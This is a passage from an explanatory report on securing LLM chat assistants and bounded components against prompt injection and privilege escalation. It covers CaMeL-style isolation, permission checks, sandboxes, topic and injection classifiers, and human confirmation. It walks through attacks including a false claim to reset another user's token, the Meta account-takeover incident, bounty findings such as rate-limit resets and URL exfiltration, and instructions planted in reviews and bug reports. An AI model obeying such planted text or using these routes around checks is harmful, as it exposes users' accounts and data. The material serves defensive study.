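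The second gap is that the ordinary code around CaMeL's interpreter reruns a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it, and enough attempts can reveal all of it. Neither gap is easy for an outsider to exploit, because the privileged model writes the program without reading the outsider's text. But the policies exist partly to catch bad programs, and a bad program could use either gap to get past them.

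The check in the Abstract-Concrete-Execute design would probably catch the first kind of leak, because it examines both branches of a condition before the program runs. But Li and colleagues say they can't formally guarantee that it protects private data, because their plans are written in Python, whose behaviour is too complex. Garby and colleagues avoided this problem by designing their own small language. They gave a computer-checked proof that programs in it can't leak labelled data through the data they pass on or the branches they take, except for what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. The proof covers the software that runs the agent, but not whether a developer labelled the right data as secret.

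## Which limits must ordinary code enforce?

CaMeL and FIDES keep a stranger's text from determining an assistant's actions, but they don't protect the shop from its customers. Whether a customer may have a refund depends on records and permissions, which ordinary code can check the same way every time, however persuasive the customer is.

### A rule in the prompt is not a permission

Include Security describes a hypothetical support chatbot that can reset any account's security token. Its system prompt tells the model to let users reset only their own. When a user named Eve asks it to reset Bob's token, the model refuses. Eve then writes that Bob has requested the reset, and the model grants it. The login already identifies the user as Eve, but the surrounding program leaves the model to decide who is making the request.

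In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) measured how often models break rules of this kind. The test had 200 tasks that tempted a model to use a tool outside its role. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics assistant to override its access controls and refund $5,000. With no rules in the prompt, three models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of the tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and banned all others, the rate fell to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Uppala then put a program between the model and the tools, which removed the forbidden tools from the model's list and checked each call again. This design guaranteed a rate of zero, and the test confirmed it.

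These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the test forced the models to call a tool every time. In a separate test that let them decline, Claude Haiku 4.5, restricted only by its prompt, called no tool for 99% of requests that its permitted tools couldn't fulfil, compared with only 13% for Llama. The models are also small or no longer current. But even a 1% failure rate would let in an attacker who can try a few hundred times.

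Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. David C argues that developers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should focus on limiting what the system can do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call for an authorization check at every tool call, not just at the start, because an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack authority for a particular action.

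### The user's own rights on every call

Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends that a model acting for a user have that user's permissions, rather than those of a more powerful account belonging to the app. Otherwise, users could get the model to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. This is a form of privilege escalation, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies list among the risks of AI agents.

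Version B can apply this through the arrangement from Include Security described earlier, in which the login determines the account. The refund tool has no field for an account number, so the code takes it from the session, the server's record of who has logged in. The other details of a refund need similar treatment:

| Detail | Where it comes from | What code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The login session | The session is still valid |
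| Order | The model | The order belongs to that account |
| Reason | The model | It is on the list and fits the delivery record |
| Amount | The order record | It doesn't exceed the price paid, less earlier refunds |
| Where the money goes | The original payment | The payment went through |

With these checks, even a customer who took complete control of the model could do little more than on an ordinary refund form.

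Limiting a model to its user's rights offers less protection when someone else wrote the text it reads. If an assistant reads a manager's email with all of the manager's rights, anyone who hides an instruction in a message could use any of those rights. David C recommends a stricter rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Cline's issue sorter would have had no shell access, because members of the public wrote the issues. The rule would also leave an email assistant able to do almost nothing after reading a stranger's message, unless its designers used one of the isolation patterns described earlier.

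### When nobody is logged in: the Meta incident

Account recovery can't rely on a logged-in session, because the people who need it can't log in. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and that the assistant could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. People locked out of Instagram could ask the tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, to email them a reset link.

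From 17 April to 31 May, outsiders used the tool to take over other people's accounts. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 20,225. That is probably a maximum. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls its count of 37 users in that state an upper bound, because some of the logins may have been by the real owners. The intruders could have read private messages, dates of birth and other data, but Meta said it didn't know what, if anything, they read. The accounts taken over at the time included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora.

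Much of the press described hackers tricking a chatbot. Krebs on Security reported on a video in which someone asks the assistant to link an account to a new email address and then receives a password reset code there. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, compared this to talking human support staff into giving access.

Meta disagreed, writing in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and blaming "a bug in a separate code path". Because of the bug, the system sent the link without checking that the address in the request matched the one on the account. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that some internal checks had failed and that the AI agent wasn't the cause (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*).

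The available facts fit Meta's explanation better. The request quoted from the video contains no cover story and no attempt to override the assistant's instructions. Willison (2026) thought it barely counted as prompt injection. Saying that hackers tricked the model suggests that it was supposed to refuse, but neither the press reports nor Meta's letter shows that it was. The attack also failed on accounts with two-factor authentication. Persuading the assistant to send a link wasn't enough for those accounts, because the login system also required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

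However, the only detailed explanation comes from Meta, which has an interest in defending its product. "Functioned as intended" is also generous. Meta had let strangers start a password reset in conversation and choose the address the link would be sent to, so an account without two-factor authentication depended entirely on the address check. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation but still describes the flaw as letting people trick the chatbot.

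Under either explanation, the missing check belonged in ordinary code. If hackers tricked the model, Meta had relied on it to do a check that code should have done. If Meta is right, code was supposed to do the check and didn't, and an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have had the same flaw. Meta's remedies are consistent with this. It disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding links and promised to repair the address check before relaunching. The letter doesn't mention any change to the model.

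Comparing addresses would shut out a genuine owner who had also lost access to their email. That person needs another way to prove ownership, perhaps an identity document. A model can explain the process and collect the evidence, but code should withhold the link until the evidence has passed a separate check.

### When two programs read one address differently

Even when a system has identity checks, they can fail. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes research that earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends from bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire work for Intigriti, a company that runs bounty programmes.

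Many of the flaws were outside the model. Some services accepted the sender's address on an email as proof of identity, although senders can forge it. Others verified the address, but the program that verified it extracted the attacker's real address, while the program that looked up the account extracted the victim's from the same text. An attacker could therefore pass the check and receive the victim's data.

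A service can avoid such disagreements by converting the verified address into an account number once and using only that number afterwards. The model never needs to handle the address.

Other attacks did depend on the model. Some agents followed instructions planted in emails, and one cited a stranger's forum comment about a discount as if it were company information. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't say how much of the money each flaw earned. Their work is good evidence that these flaws exist in real services, but they don't say how many services they tested, so it can't show how common the flaws are.

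### Narrow tools

A permission check is easier to write for a tool that does only one thing. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a nonprofit that works on software security, gives the example of an assistant that summarises email. The assistant only needs to read messages, so its mail tool shouldn't be able to send or delete them. OWASP also advises developers to avoid, where possible, open-ended tools such as one that runs any shell command or fetches any web address.

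A tool that only reads web pages can still leak secrets. A prompt injection can make the model include a secret in the address it requests, and whoever runs the site can then read it. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a login code leaking this way.

In version B, a tool that refunds one order can apply every check in the table above. If the model instead had a tool that ran any database query, it could write a refund straight into the shop's records and bypass all of those checks.

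### Isolation for agents that need general tools

Some agents can't work with narrow tools alone. A coding agent has to run programs that didn't exist when it was built, so developers limit what those programs can access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding tool, does this with a sandbox. The operating system enforces the limits, so they also apply to any program the agent starts.

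File isolation restricts the agent to certain folders, and network isolation restricts it to approved servers. Both are necessary because a hijacked agent could send the user's secret keys to an attacker if its network access were unrestricted, or escape from the sandbox and then reach the network if its file access were unrestricted.

The web version of Claude Code keeps the most sensitive credentials outside the sandbox, so an attacker who took over the agent would never see them. To upload code, the agent sends a request and a limited-use credential to a separate program. That program checks the request, including which branch of the project it would change, and only then adds the real credential.

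Isolation can't protect what the agent has to use. Anthropic warns that data the agent can read can leak through any permitted network connection, and that the agent can still alter a project folder it is allowed to edit.

### Caps and rate limits

An action that is permissible on its own may still do harm if repeated often enough. Suppose the shop's code lets version B refund up to £50 at a time, twice a month per customer, and up to £1,000 a day in total. A dishonest customer could then get at most £100 a month from one account, and someone with hundreds of accounts could get at most £1,000 in a day. OWASP's *LLM08*, from an earlier edition of its guidance, similarly suggests limiting how fast an assistant can send email. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting the combined effect of many calls one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

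A limit has to count the right thing. One agent that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire tested limited guesses at a login code, but it counted them by the email address as typed, so the attacker got three more guesses by writing the same address another way. Three guesses at a six-digit code have a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of success. If the attacker restarted the count 10,000 times and the code never changed, the chance would be 3%. Counting guesses by account, across chat, email and telephone, would prevent these restarts.

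Counts can also reveal that another control has failed. During Meta's 45-day incident, outsiders took over up to about 450 accounts a day on average. A separate program that counted reset links sent to addresses not on file could have raised an alarm much sooner, even with the original check broken.

### Asking a person to confirm

Include Security recommends that users confirm an agent's actions through the ordinary interface, outside the model. The code should write the confirmation question from the actual request, including the amount and the recipient, because an injected instruction could make the model describe the action falsely.

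Confirmation protects only the person who gives it. If version B asks a customer to confirm a refund, the customer can catch a mistake, but a dishonest customer will agree. Account recovery has the same problem, because the person in the conversation may be the attacker. The shop needs an employee to check unusual refunds carefully before approving them.

People often approve dangerous commands when asked to review them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding tool and approved or refused its commands. When the researchers replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous one, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic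 was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants did. But 35% also let it read private messages.

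Another group in Yan's study first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison between groups wasn't fully randomized. Even so, letting participants set firm rules in advance didn't help much, because they set few firm ones.

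Similar problems appear in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A user who approves a command to run a script, for instance, also approves whatever the script contains.

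Even careful reviewers can miss a mistake that looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants who missed them were often very confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people reviewing a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. An attacker can also mislead the reviewer directly. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe emails that show a person an innocent message while the agent reads a different one.

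Fewer and clearer permission requests should help people review them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge. Anthropic's sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether an action can be undone, so that people can focus on the actions that can't.

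Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, far more than the testers did. The check is itself a model and missed the other 11%, so it can't replace firm limits in code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Chat and embedded components need the same limits

Permission checks, narrow tools, isolation and caps protect a chat assistant and an embedded component equally well, because they restrict actions regardless of the conversation that led to them. They are harder to apply in some embedded components. A customer who logs in to version B has an account with defined rights, but a component that reads public bug reports has no logged-in user, so its operator has to decide which actions those reports may trigger. An unattended component also has nobody to ask for confirmation, unless it can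 hold an action until an employee is available.

In both designs, these limits wouldn't prevent the unfair shortlists or invented discounts described earlier, because a permitted action can still be the wrong one.

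## How far can a chat service be bounded while remaining a chat?

Permission checks and caps would stop version B of the shop from paying out too much, but that version could still write a student's history essay or invent a discount. To prevent that, the shop has to limit what people can use the conversation for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this the largest problem for customer-service chatbots. Their example is a furniture retailer's assistant that answers questions about opening hours, promotions and dimensions, and also files returns, schedules installations and cancels orders. The main risk is what customers type, because the assistant's information comes from the company's own documents, which are unlikely to contain hidden instructions as long as they leave out customer reviews.

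An operator can narrow such an assistant in several ways, listed here roughly from the weakest guarantee to the strongest:

| Method | What enforces the limit | What still holds if an attacker controls the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt that states the topic | The model | Nothing |
| Topic or injection classifier | Usually another model | Nothing, once a message has passed the classifier |
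| Training for a narrow scope | The model | Nothing |
| List of permitted requests | Ordinary code | Only listed requests run |
| Fixed actions with prepared or quoted answers | Ordinary code | Only listed requests run, and users see only approved text |

### Telling the model to stay on topic

The easiest way to bound a chat service is to add a sentence to the system prompt, such as "Answer only questions about our furniture." The operator can write it in a minute and change it at any time. But the model has to interpret it for every message, so a customer who asks how to get red wine out of a rug may get an answer one day and a refusal the next. A stricter sentence would produce more of these refusals.

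Models have not reliably followed instructions to stay within a particular job. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, tested whether models given a job accept the requests that belong to it and refuse the rest, and even the strongest fell far short of reliable. Models refused off-topic requests substantially more often when text added to the prompt directed them back to the user's query or the system prompt, but better prompting still leaves the model to decide what to refuse. The benchmark dates from September 2025, so current models may do better.

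Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly expect that an assistant limited to booking appointments only by its system prompt would be as flexible as possible, but vulnerable to every kind of prompt injection.

### Topic filters

A topic filter uses a separate classifier, rather than the assistant, to determine whether each message is on topic. Code rejects off-topic messages before the assistant sees them.

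An operator can build a filter for off-topic messages before it has any real customers. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) defines a message as off-topic if it is irrelevant to the scope set in the system prompt. It uses a language model to generate system prompts for many kinds of service, along with on-topic and off-topic messages for each. The filter learns from pairs of system prompt and message. Because it learns to compare the two rather than recognise one subject, an operator could in principle use it for a new service without retraining it.

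Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a topic filter to wrongly refuse some messages in the furniture shop, but not to make the assistant much less useful. The filter's main weakness is that it accepts or rejects each message as a whole. Suppose a customer writes, "How wide is the grey sofa, and can you write 500 words on the causes of the First World War?" Because the message is partly about furniture, the filter may pass all of it to the assistant, including the request for an essay.

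Splitting each message into separate requests would help, but a model would probably have to do the splitting. Some requests also can't be split, such as one for an essay on the history of the armchair, because it is both homework and about furniture.

A message can also be on topic and still be an attack. In the booking example, a user reserves a table for three and asks whether a friend has any bookings that week, supposedly to plan a surprise party. Both requests concern bookings, so the filter has no reason to block the second. The protection has to come from giving the assistant no more access to the calendar than the user has.

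Some systems check the assistant's reply instead of the user's message. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes an assistant that may talk only about wizards. A second model reads the user's message and the assistant's reply, writes one sentence of reasoning, and then answers yes or no on whether the assistant left the topic. A reply explaining that the assistant can discuss only wizards counts as staying on topic.

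Checking the reply suits mixed messages better. If the furniture assistant gives the width of the sofa and ignores the request for an essay, the customer gets a useful answer, and if it writes the essay, the checker can examine it directly. However, the shop has to hold each reply until the check finishes, which slows the chat. The checker also reads the customer's words, so an injection can mislead it too.

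### Injection classifiers

An injection classifier checks messages for attempts to override the operator's instructions, whatever the messages are about. It usually gives each message a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which code blocks the message. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more messages from honest customers.

Honest customers send most of the messages, so even a classifier that rarely flags them by mistake can block more honest messages than attacks. Suppose the furniture shop receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 50 are attacks, and its classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. The classifier would block 45 attacks and about 100 honest messages a day, and it would miss five attacks.

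Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested several kinds of classifier on messages from collections not used in their training. Some counted words and phrases, some used a numerical representation of a message's meaning, and some were small language models trained for the task. The small language models did best overall, but no classifier was best everywhere, and the results depended heavily on the threshold for flagging a message. Simple word counts were unexpectedly competitive with the language models on one collection, which paired real attacks with harmless messages that used suspicious words such as "ignore".

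A classifier that reacts to words like "ignore" could flag a furniture customer who writes "Ignore my last message, I meant the oak table." Even a classifier that ranks messages well can be hard to use if its scores don't match real probabilities. An operator might choose a threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages in testing, then find that it flags a far larger share of harmless messages from real customers.

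Akinrele and Gowda also wrote a set of rules whose scores are easy to inspect. One test message told the model to drop its earlier instructions and encode a secret word. It scored 8.4, with 3.6 for the override, 2.8 for the encoding and 2.0 for combining them. Another message asked the model to play a criminal and describe how to carry out a phishing attack by text message. It was harmful but scored only 0.9 because it didn't try to override anything. They designed the rules to add evidence to other classifiers, and the second message shows why an operator can't rely on an injection score to catch jailbreaks.

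Results from one kind of text may not carry over to another. The general-purpose detectors that did badly on résumés might do better on furniture questions, but an operator would have to test them on its own messages.

Code can reduce the damage from errors by blocking only the messages with the highest scores, passing those with the lowest, and sending the uncertain middle to a stronger model or an employee. Each uncertain message then costs more to handle, but the service refuses fewer honest customers over a middling score.

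### Training a model for one topic

An operator can also fine-tune the assistant, which means continuing its training on examples chosen for a particular purpose. For the furniture shop, these would be customer questions paired with good answers and unrelated requests paired with polite refusals. This trains the model itself to stay on topic, so the operator doesn't have to rely on one sentence in a long prompt.

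Developers can also train a model to obey system prompts in general. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) presents training data built around system prompts on many subjects. It describes using a model to write realistic user messages that each tempt an assistant to break one particular rule. A model that learned general obedience well could move from serving a furniture shop to serving a bank without retraining, while a model trained only for the shop would need new training whenever the shop added a service.

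Neither kind of training removes what the model already knows. A furniture assistant made from a general-purpose model can still write essays, and may do so if a request is worded in an unfamiliar way. False refusals occur on requests that the training examples cover poorly. If every example about money was an off-topic request that the model learned to refuse, it may also refuse to discuss paying for a sofa in instalments. Fine-tuning can also weaken earlier training, including the training to refuse harmful requests, so the operator has to repeat its safety tests afterwards.

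Whether a fine-tuned model strays less often than one behind a good classifier depends on the training examples and the users. The table places training below classifiers because fine-tuning changes the model's usual behavior, whereas a message that gets past a classifier reaches a model whose behavior is unchanged. An operator that needs either will often want both, though even together they reduce failures without eliminating them.

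### A list of permitted requests

Developers can limit a chat service to a list of requests that an honest customer might make, such as "What is your return policy?" or "Cancel my order." When a message arrives, software finds the closest entry on the list. If the match is close enough, the software acts on that entry instead of the customer's own words. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest measuring closeness with embeddings. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If **a** is the list for the message and **b** the list for a permitted request, their cosine similarity is

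cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

where **a** · **b** multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |**a**| and |**b**| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The shop might require at least 0.8.

The message "Can I send it back if I hate the colour?" would probably be similar enough to the listed question about returns to match it. A message from a customer whose sofa arrived with the wrong cushions may match nothing on the list, and the system would then refuse a reasonable request. Lowering the similarity threshold would let more such messages through but would also match more of them to the wrong entry. Adding an entry for missing or incorrect parts would be better, though the developers first have to learn that customers need one.

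The message about the sofa and the First World War now does no harm, because the system carries out the matching entry from the list, not the customer's message. At most, the message matches a question about dimensions, and the system doesn't write the essay. An attacker can still word a message so that it matches the wrong entry, but every entry should be something the shop is willing to do. For entries like "Cancel my order", the customer should confirm with a button, since someone might have tricked them into pasting the message.

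Developers lose this protection if they use the list only to screen messages. In the booking example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also mention checking messages against a list and passing the approved ones to the assistant. The assistant still reads the full text of each approved message, so the list is just another topic filter, and a message that resembles a permitted request can contain anything else as well.

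### Prepared answers and quoted text

An assistant that handles only a fixed list of requests can still make false promises if it writes its own replies. The shop can prevent this by writing the replies in advance. The customer still types freely, and the model still works out what they want, but code picks the matching template and fills in the details from the shop's records. A furniture shop's assistant, for example, could send a link to the customer's last order or to the page for changing their password or payment details.

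Version A of the shop could have a chat window on the same principle, with conversations of several turns in which the model writes none of the text. If the model can't identify which order the customer means, code displays "Which order is this about?" with a button for each order. Once all three fields are complete, code applies the refund rules and sends one of a few prepared replies, with the amount taken from the order record.

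A chat limited to prepared answers can feel stiff, and it can't answer a question that nobody expected. It can also mislead by giving an accurate answer to a different question. For example, a customer who asks about returning a mattress might receive the lawyer-approved rules for sofas. Prepared text can also be harmful in itself, as it was with the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa.

Quoting allows more varied answers than templates because the operator doesn't have to write an answer for every question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their official leaflets. Depending on the country, the law may forbid such a chatbot to mention competing products or say anything that isn't in the leaflet. If someone taking sertraline asks whether they can take paracetamol for a headache, even "go see a doctor and ask" could count as medical advice.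 The chatbot could also give a wrong answer, such as "no" to a question about nausea when the leaflet mentions a slight chance of it.

Asking the model to cite the leaflet would make its answers easier to check, but the model would still write them, and a user could still persuade it to write an illegal one. In the safer design, the model finds the relevant passages and the user sees only those passages. The simplest way to enforce this is to have the model return passage numbers, which code replaces with the text. A leaflet with 40 passages allows 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, selections. That is too many to review, unlike the shop's 48 combinations of intent and reason, but every sentence in them comes from the leaflet.

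The model can still select the wrong passages. A user could persuade it to leave out the contraindications, which say who must not take the medicine. Every sentence in the reply would then be approved, but the reply could still lead someone to take a drug that is dangerous for them. This could also happen by accident, for example if a user asks only about the dose. Code can reduce this risk by always showing the contraindications, but the answers would be longer and people might stop reading them.

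Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a friendlier variant in which a model summarises the selected passages without seeing the user's question. The user then can't influence the wording directly, but the text is no longer a quotation, and the model might misreport a slight risk of nausea as no risk. For information about a medicine, quoting the passages seems better, even if they read stiffly.

### Limits on the conversation itself

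An operator can also limit how long a conversation lasts and how much of it the model sees. The operator can combine these limits with any of the methods above.

A turn cap ends a conversation after a fixed number of exchanges, which ordinary code can count exactly. It saves money. Splitting the 40-exchange conversation described earlier into four conversations of ten exchanges each would cut the tokens processed from about 164,000 to 44,000.

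The safety benefit is less certain. In the experiment by Salmani and Lewis, small models began to give more unsafe replies around their second reply, so a cap of ten exchanges would come too late to prevent much of the decline in safety. A cap of two would prevent more of it but would barely allow a conversation. A persistent user can also start a new conversation, unless the operator counts exchanges by account. The cap does stop concessions from building up for hours in one conversation, which matters most if earlier concessions make later ones easier to get.

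A cap also cuts off honest people with complicated problems. A chat that ends suddenly could harm someone in distress, so the last permitted turn should refer them to a person or another source of help.

Giving the model a fresh context for each request goes further than a cap, because nothing from an earlier message can influence a later answer. The customer then can't refer back to an earlier message by asking about "the blue one". Code can restore some of this ability by storing a few checked facts, such as the product number of the last sofa shown, instead of the conversation. If the customer then asks about "the blue one", the model receives the product number and a list of colours, but none of the customer's earlier words. A customer who spent three messages describing a small flat would still have to describe it again.

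When a bounded chat can't handle a request, it can hand the conversation to a person. In the medical example described earlier, the model sends the question to a doctor when it finds no suitable answer in its database.

The doctor is also a safeguard, since they will probably recognise an obvious attempt at manipulation in the model's summary of the symptoms. But an attacker can hide instructions in characters that a model reads and a person can't see, so code should remove such characters before anyone relies on the doctor to spot manipulation. Handover also needs available staff. If a furniture shop sends every refused message to two employees, customers with unusual problems will wait, and the shop will be tempted to loosen its filters.

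### Restricted modes in general-purpose assistants

A general-purpose assistant can't use a topic filter, because people use it for every topic, but it can still be limited in what it connects to. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting that limits these connections, at first for organisations. OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting is designed for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and OpenAI says most people don't need it.

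Lockdown Mode tries to prevent the last step of a theft. An injection may get ChatGPT to collect private information from a conversation, but the attacker gains nothing unless that information leaves. The setting therefore closes many of the ways out:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages |
| Images in ordinary replies | May not appear |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
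| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Can't get access to the network |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, but users can upload their own |
| Memory, sharing a conversation, generating images | Unchanged |

Using stored copies of web pages prevents the leak through web addresses described earlier, because no request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI calls such limits deterministic, meaning that they apply every time, whether or not a model recognises an attack. Willison (2026) wrote that the feature "looks really good to me".

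The setting does little to control the content of the model's answers. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that an injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. It also warns that data may still leak through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI fixed a flaw, found by the security company Check Point, that had let attackers get around Lockdown Mode and take data from chats.

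On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks connected apps from accessing outside services live or making changes when doing so would conflict with its protections. In an organisation's managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically turn apps off, because some essential work depends on them. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them to avoid any action whose effects an attacker might see, even in an app they trust. For instance, an assistant that can post to a public forum can send data out even if it can't browse the web.

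With the setting on, long research tasks are impossible, and search results may be out of date or missing, so a user can't rely on the assistant for this morning's news. Users with personal accounts can turn the setting off for a single chat. This makes it less inconvenient, but a user in a hurry may turn it off in a chat that contains a malicious file. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

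For users who don't choose Lockdown Mode, OpenAI labels certain features "Elevated Risk", such as letting Codex use the internet. The company acknowledges that the industry's protections don't yet fully address some of the risks of connecting to networks. The labeled features still work, and the user has to judge the danger, much as with a permission request.

Lockdown Mode leaves an assistant few ways to send data out but lets the user discuss anything with it. The furniture shop's filter limits the topic instead, so its assistant can discuss only furniture but may still cancel an order. An operator can combine the two approaches, and a chat that runs only listed requests and answers only in prepared text comes close to doing so. Such a chat has most of the protection of version A but also many of its limits. It can't explain, compare or advise in words that nobody wrote beforehand.

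## Which approach is easier to secure, and what does the security cost?

A fair test would use the same model for the same job, once as open-ended chat and once as a bounded component, and have equally skilled attackers try to break both. For the online shop, researchers would send versions A and B the same refund requests from the same mix of honest and dishonest customers. They would let the attackers study and adapt to each design, then compare how many honest customers got the right result and how much money the shop lost.

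Counting successful attacks would not be enough, because a successful attack on version A gets a customer one undeserved refund, while one on version B could also produce a false promise that the shop has to honour. The result would also depend on the choice of tasks. A test of refunds alone would leave out the other questions version B can answer, while version A would fail most of a test covering everything customers ask, because it was not designed for most of those questions.

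*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a direct comparison of open-ended chat with a bounded component, but it tests an ordinary agent against a restricted one, and neither is an open-ended chat. The benchmark tests of CaMeL, FIDES and their successors also compare agents with agents, so the evidence from these experiments on chat versus components is indirect.

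### Passing numbers instead of sentences

Jacob and colleagues build on Willison's dual-model design, in which the privileged model receives almost no information about the content of the untrusted text. Their design lets the quarantined model send the privileged model whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these can contain an instruction. The design also limits the length of any list of values, because a long enough list of numbers could encode a sentence.

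They chose three tasks in which the right action depends on what strangers write. For each task, they built an ordinary agent and a protected agent, and ran both on the same model.

The shopping agent looks for a product in a simulated store and reads customer reviews before buying. In the attack, one review of the product the user wanted contained a false warning that the product was illegal and the agent must leave the page. In the protected version, the quarantined model gives each review separate scores from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model receives only the median scores and the number of reviews.

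The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email with an attacker, who asks for the user's whole calendar. In the protected version, the quarantined model turns the emails into a list of proposed one-hour slots. A model that hasn't read the emails writes the reply.

The bug-fixing agent repairs real faults in open-source software. The attack was an instruction at the end of the bug report to create an unrelated file. In the protected version, the quarantined model reads the report, explores the code and fills in a form with the bug's category, the likely size of the repair, and the file and line numbers of suspicious places. A planning model that has seen only the form writes three repair plans. A judge that has read the report then returns the number of the best plan, and the privileged model carries it out.

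| Task | Test size | Model | Tasks completed: ordinary | Tasks completed: protected | Successful attacks: ordinary | Successful attacks: protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 500 instructions | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 100 pairs of people | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 180 bug reports | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The small gains in the first two rows amount to three shopping instructions and one meeting, which could easily be chance. Protection did not measurably reduce those agents' performance, but the bug-fixing agent solved 42 fewer problems than the ordinary agent, a drop of about a third.

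The difference lies in how much of the stranger's text the task needs. A shopper wants to know whether other buyers liked the product, and a scheduler wants to know which hours are free. A few numbers are enough for either. A bug report, however, often explains what the program should have done. If a user reports that a list ought to show the newest entries first, the form can identify the sorting code and classify the problem as a logic flaw, but it can't convey which order the user wants. Jacob and colleagues give a similar explanation, that everyday language plays a key part in repairing these bugs. They also note that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 48.0% of the full benchmark without protection, so on this task the protection cancelled out roughly the gain from the older model to the newer one.

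The zeros in one attack column are more reliable than the ordinary agents' figures in the other. The ordinary agents faced only one fixed attack per task, so a better attack would raise their figures and a more resistant model would lower them. Their figures may also be higher because the attack asked only for an extra file, which a model might accept more readily than an order to steal something. The zeros should stay at zero even under better attacks, because a number can't carry an instruction, however it is worded.

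The guarantee does not cover false data in the right form. A misleading bug report can still lead the agent to edit correct code, and a fake review can still earn a high score. In the shop, the median gives some protection because one dishonest score among nine reviews barely moves it, but a seller who writes five of the nine controls it.

The calendar design may also have a gap that the experiment didn't test. Code copies a meeting description from the emails into the user's calendar without showing it to the privileged model, but that model can read the calendar. Unless the developer hides these descriptions from it, an instruction in one meeting's description could reach the model when it arranges the next meeting.

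### What CaMeL and FIDES cost on benchmarks
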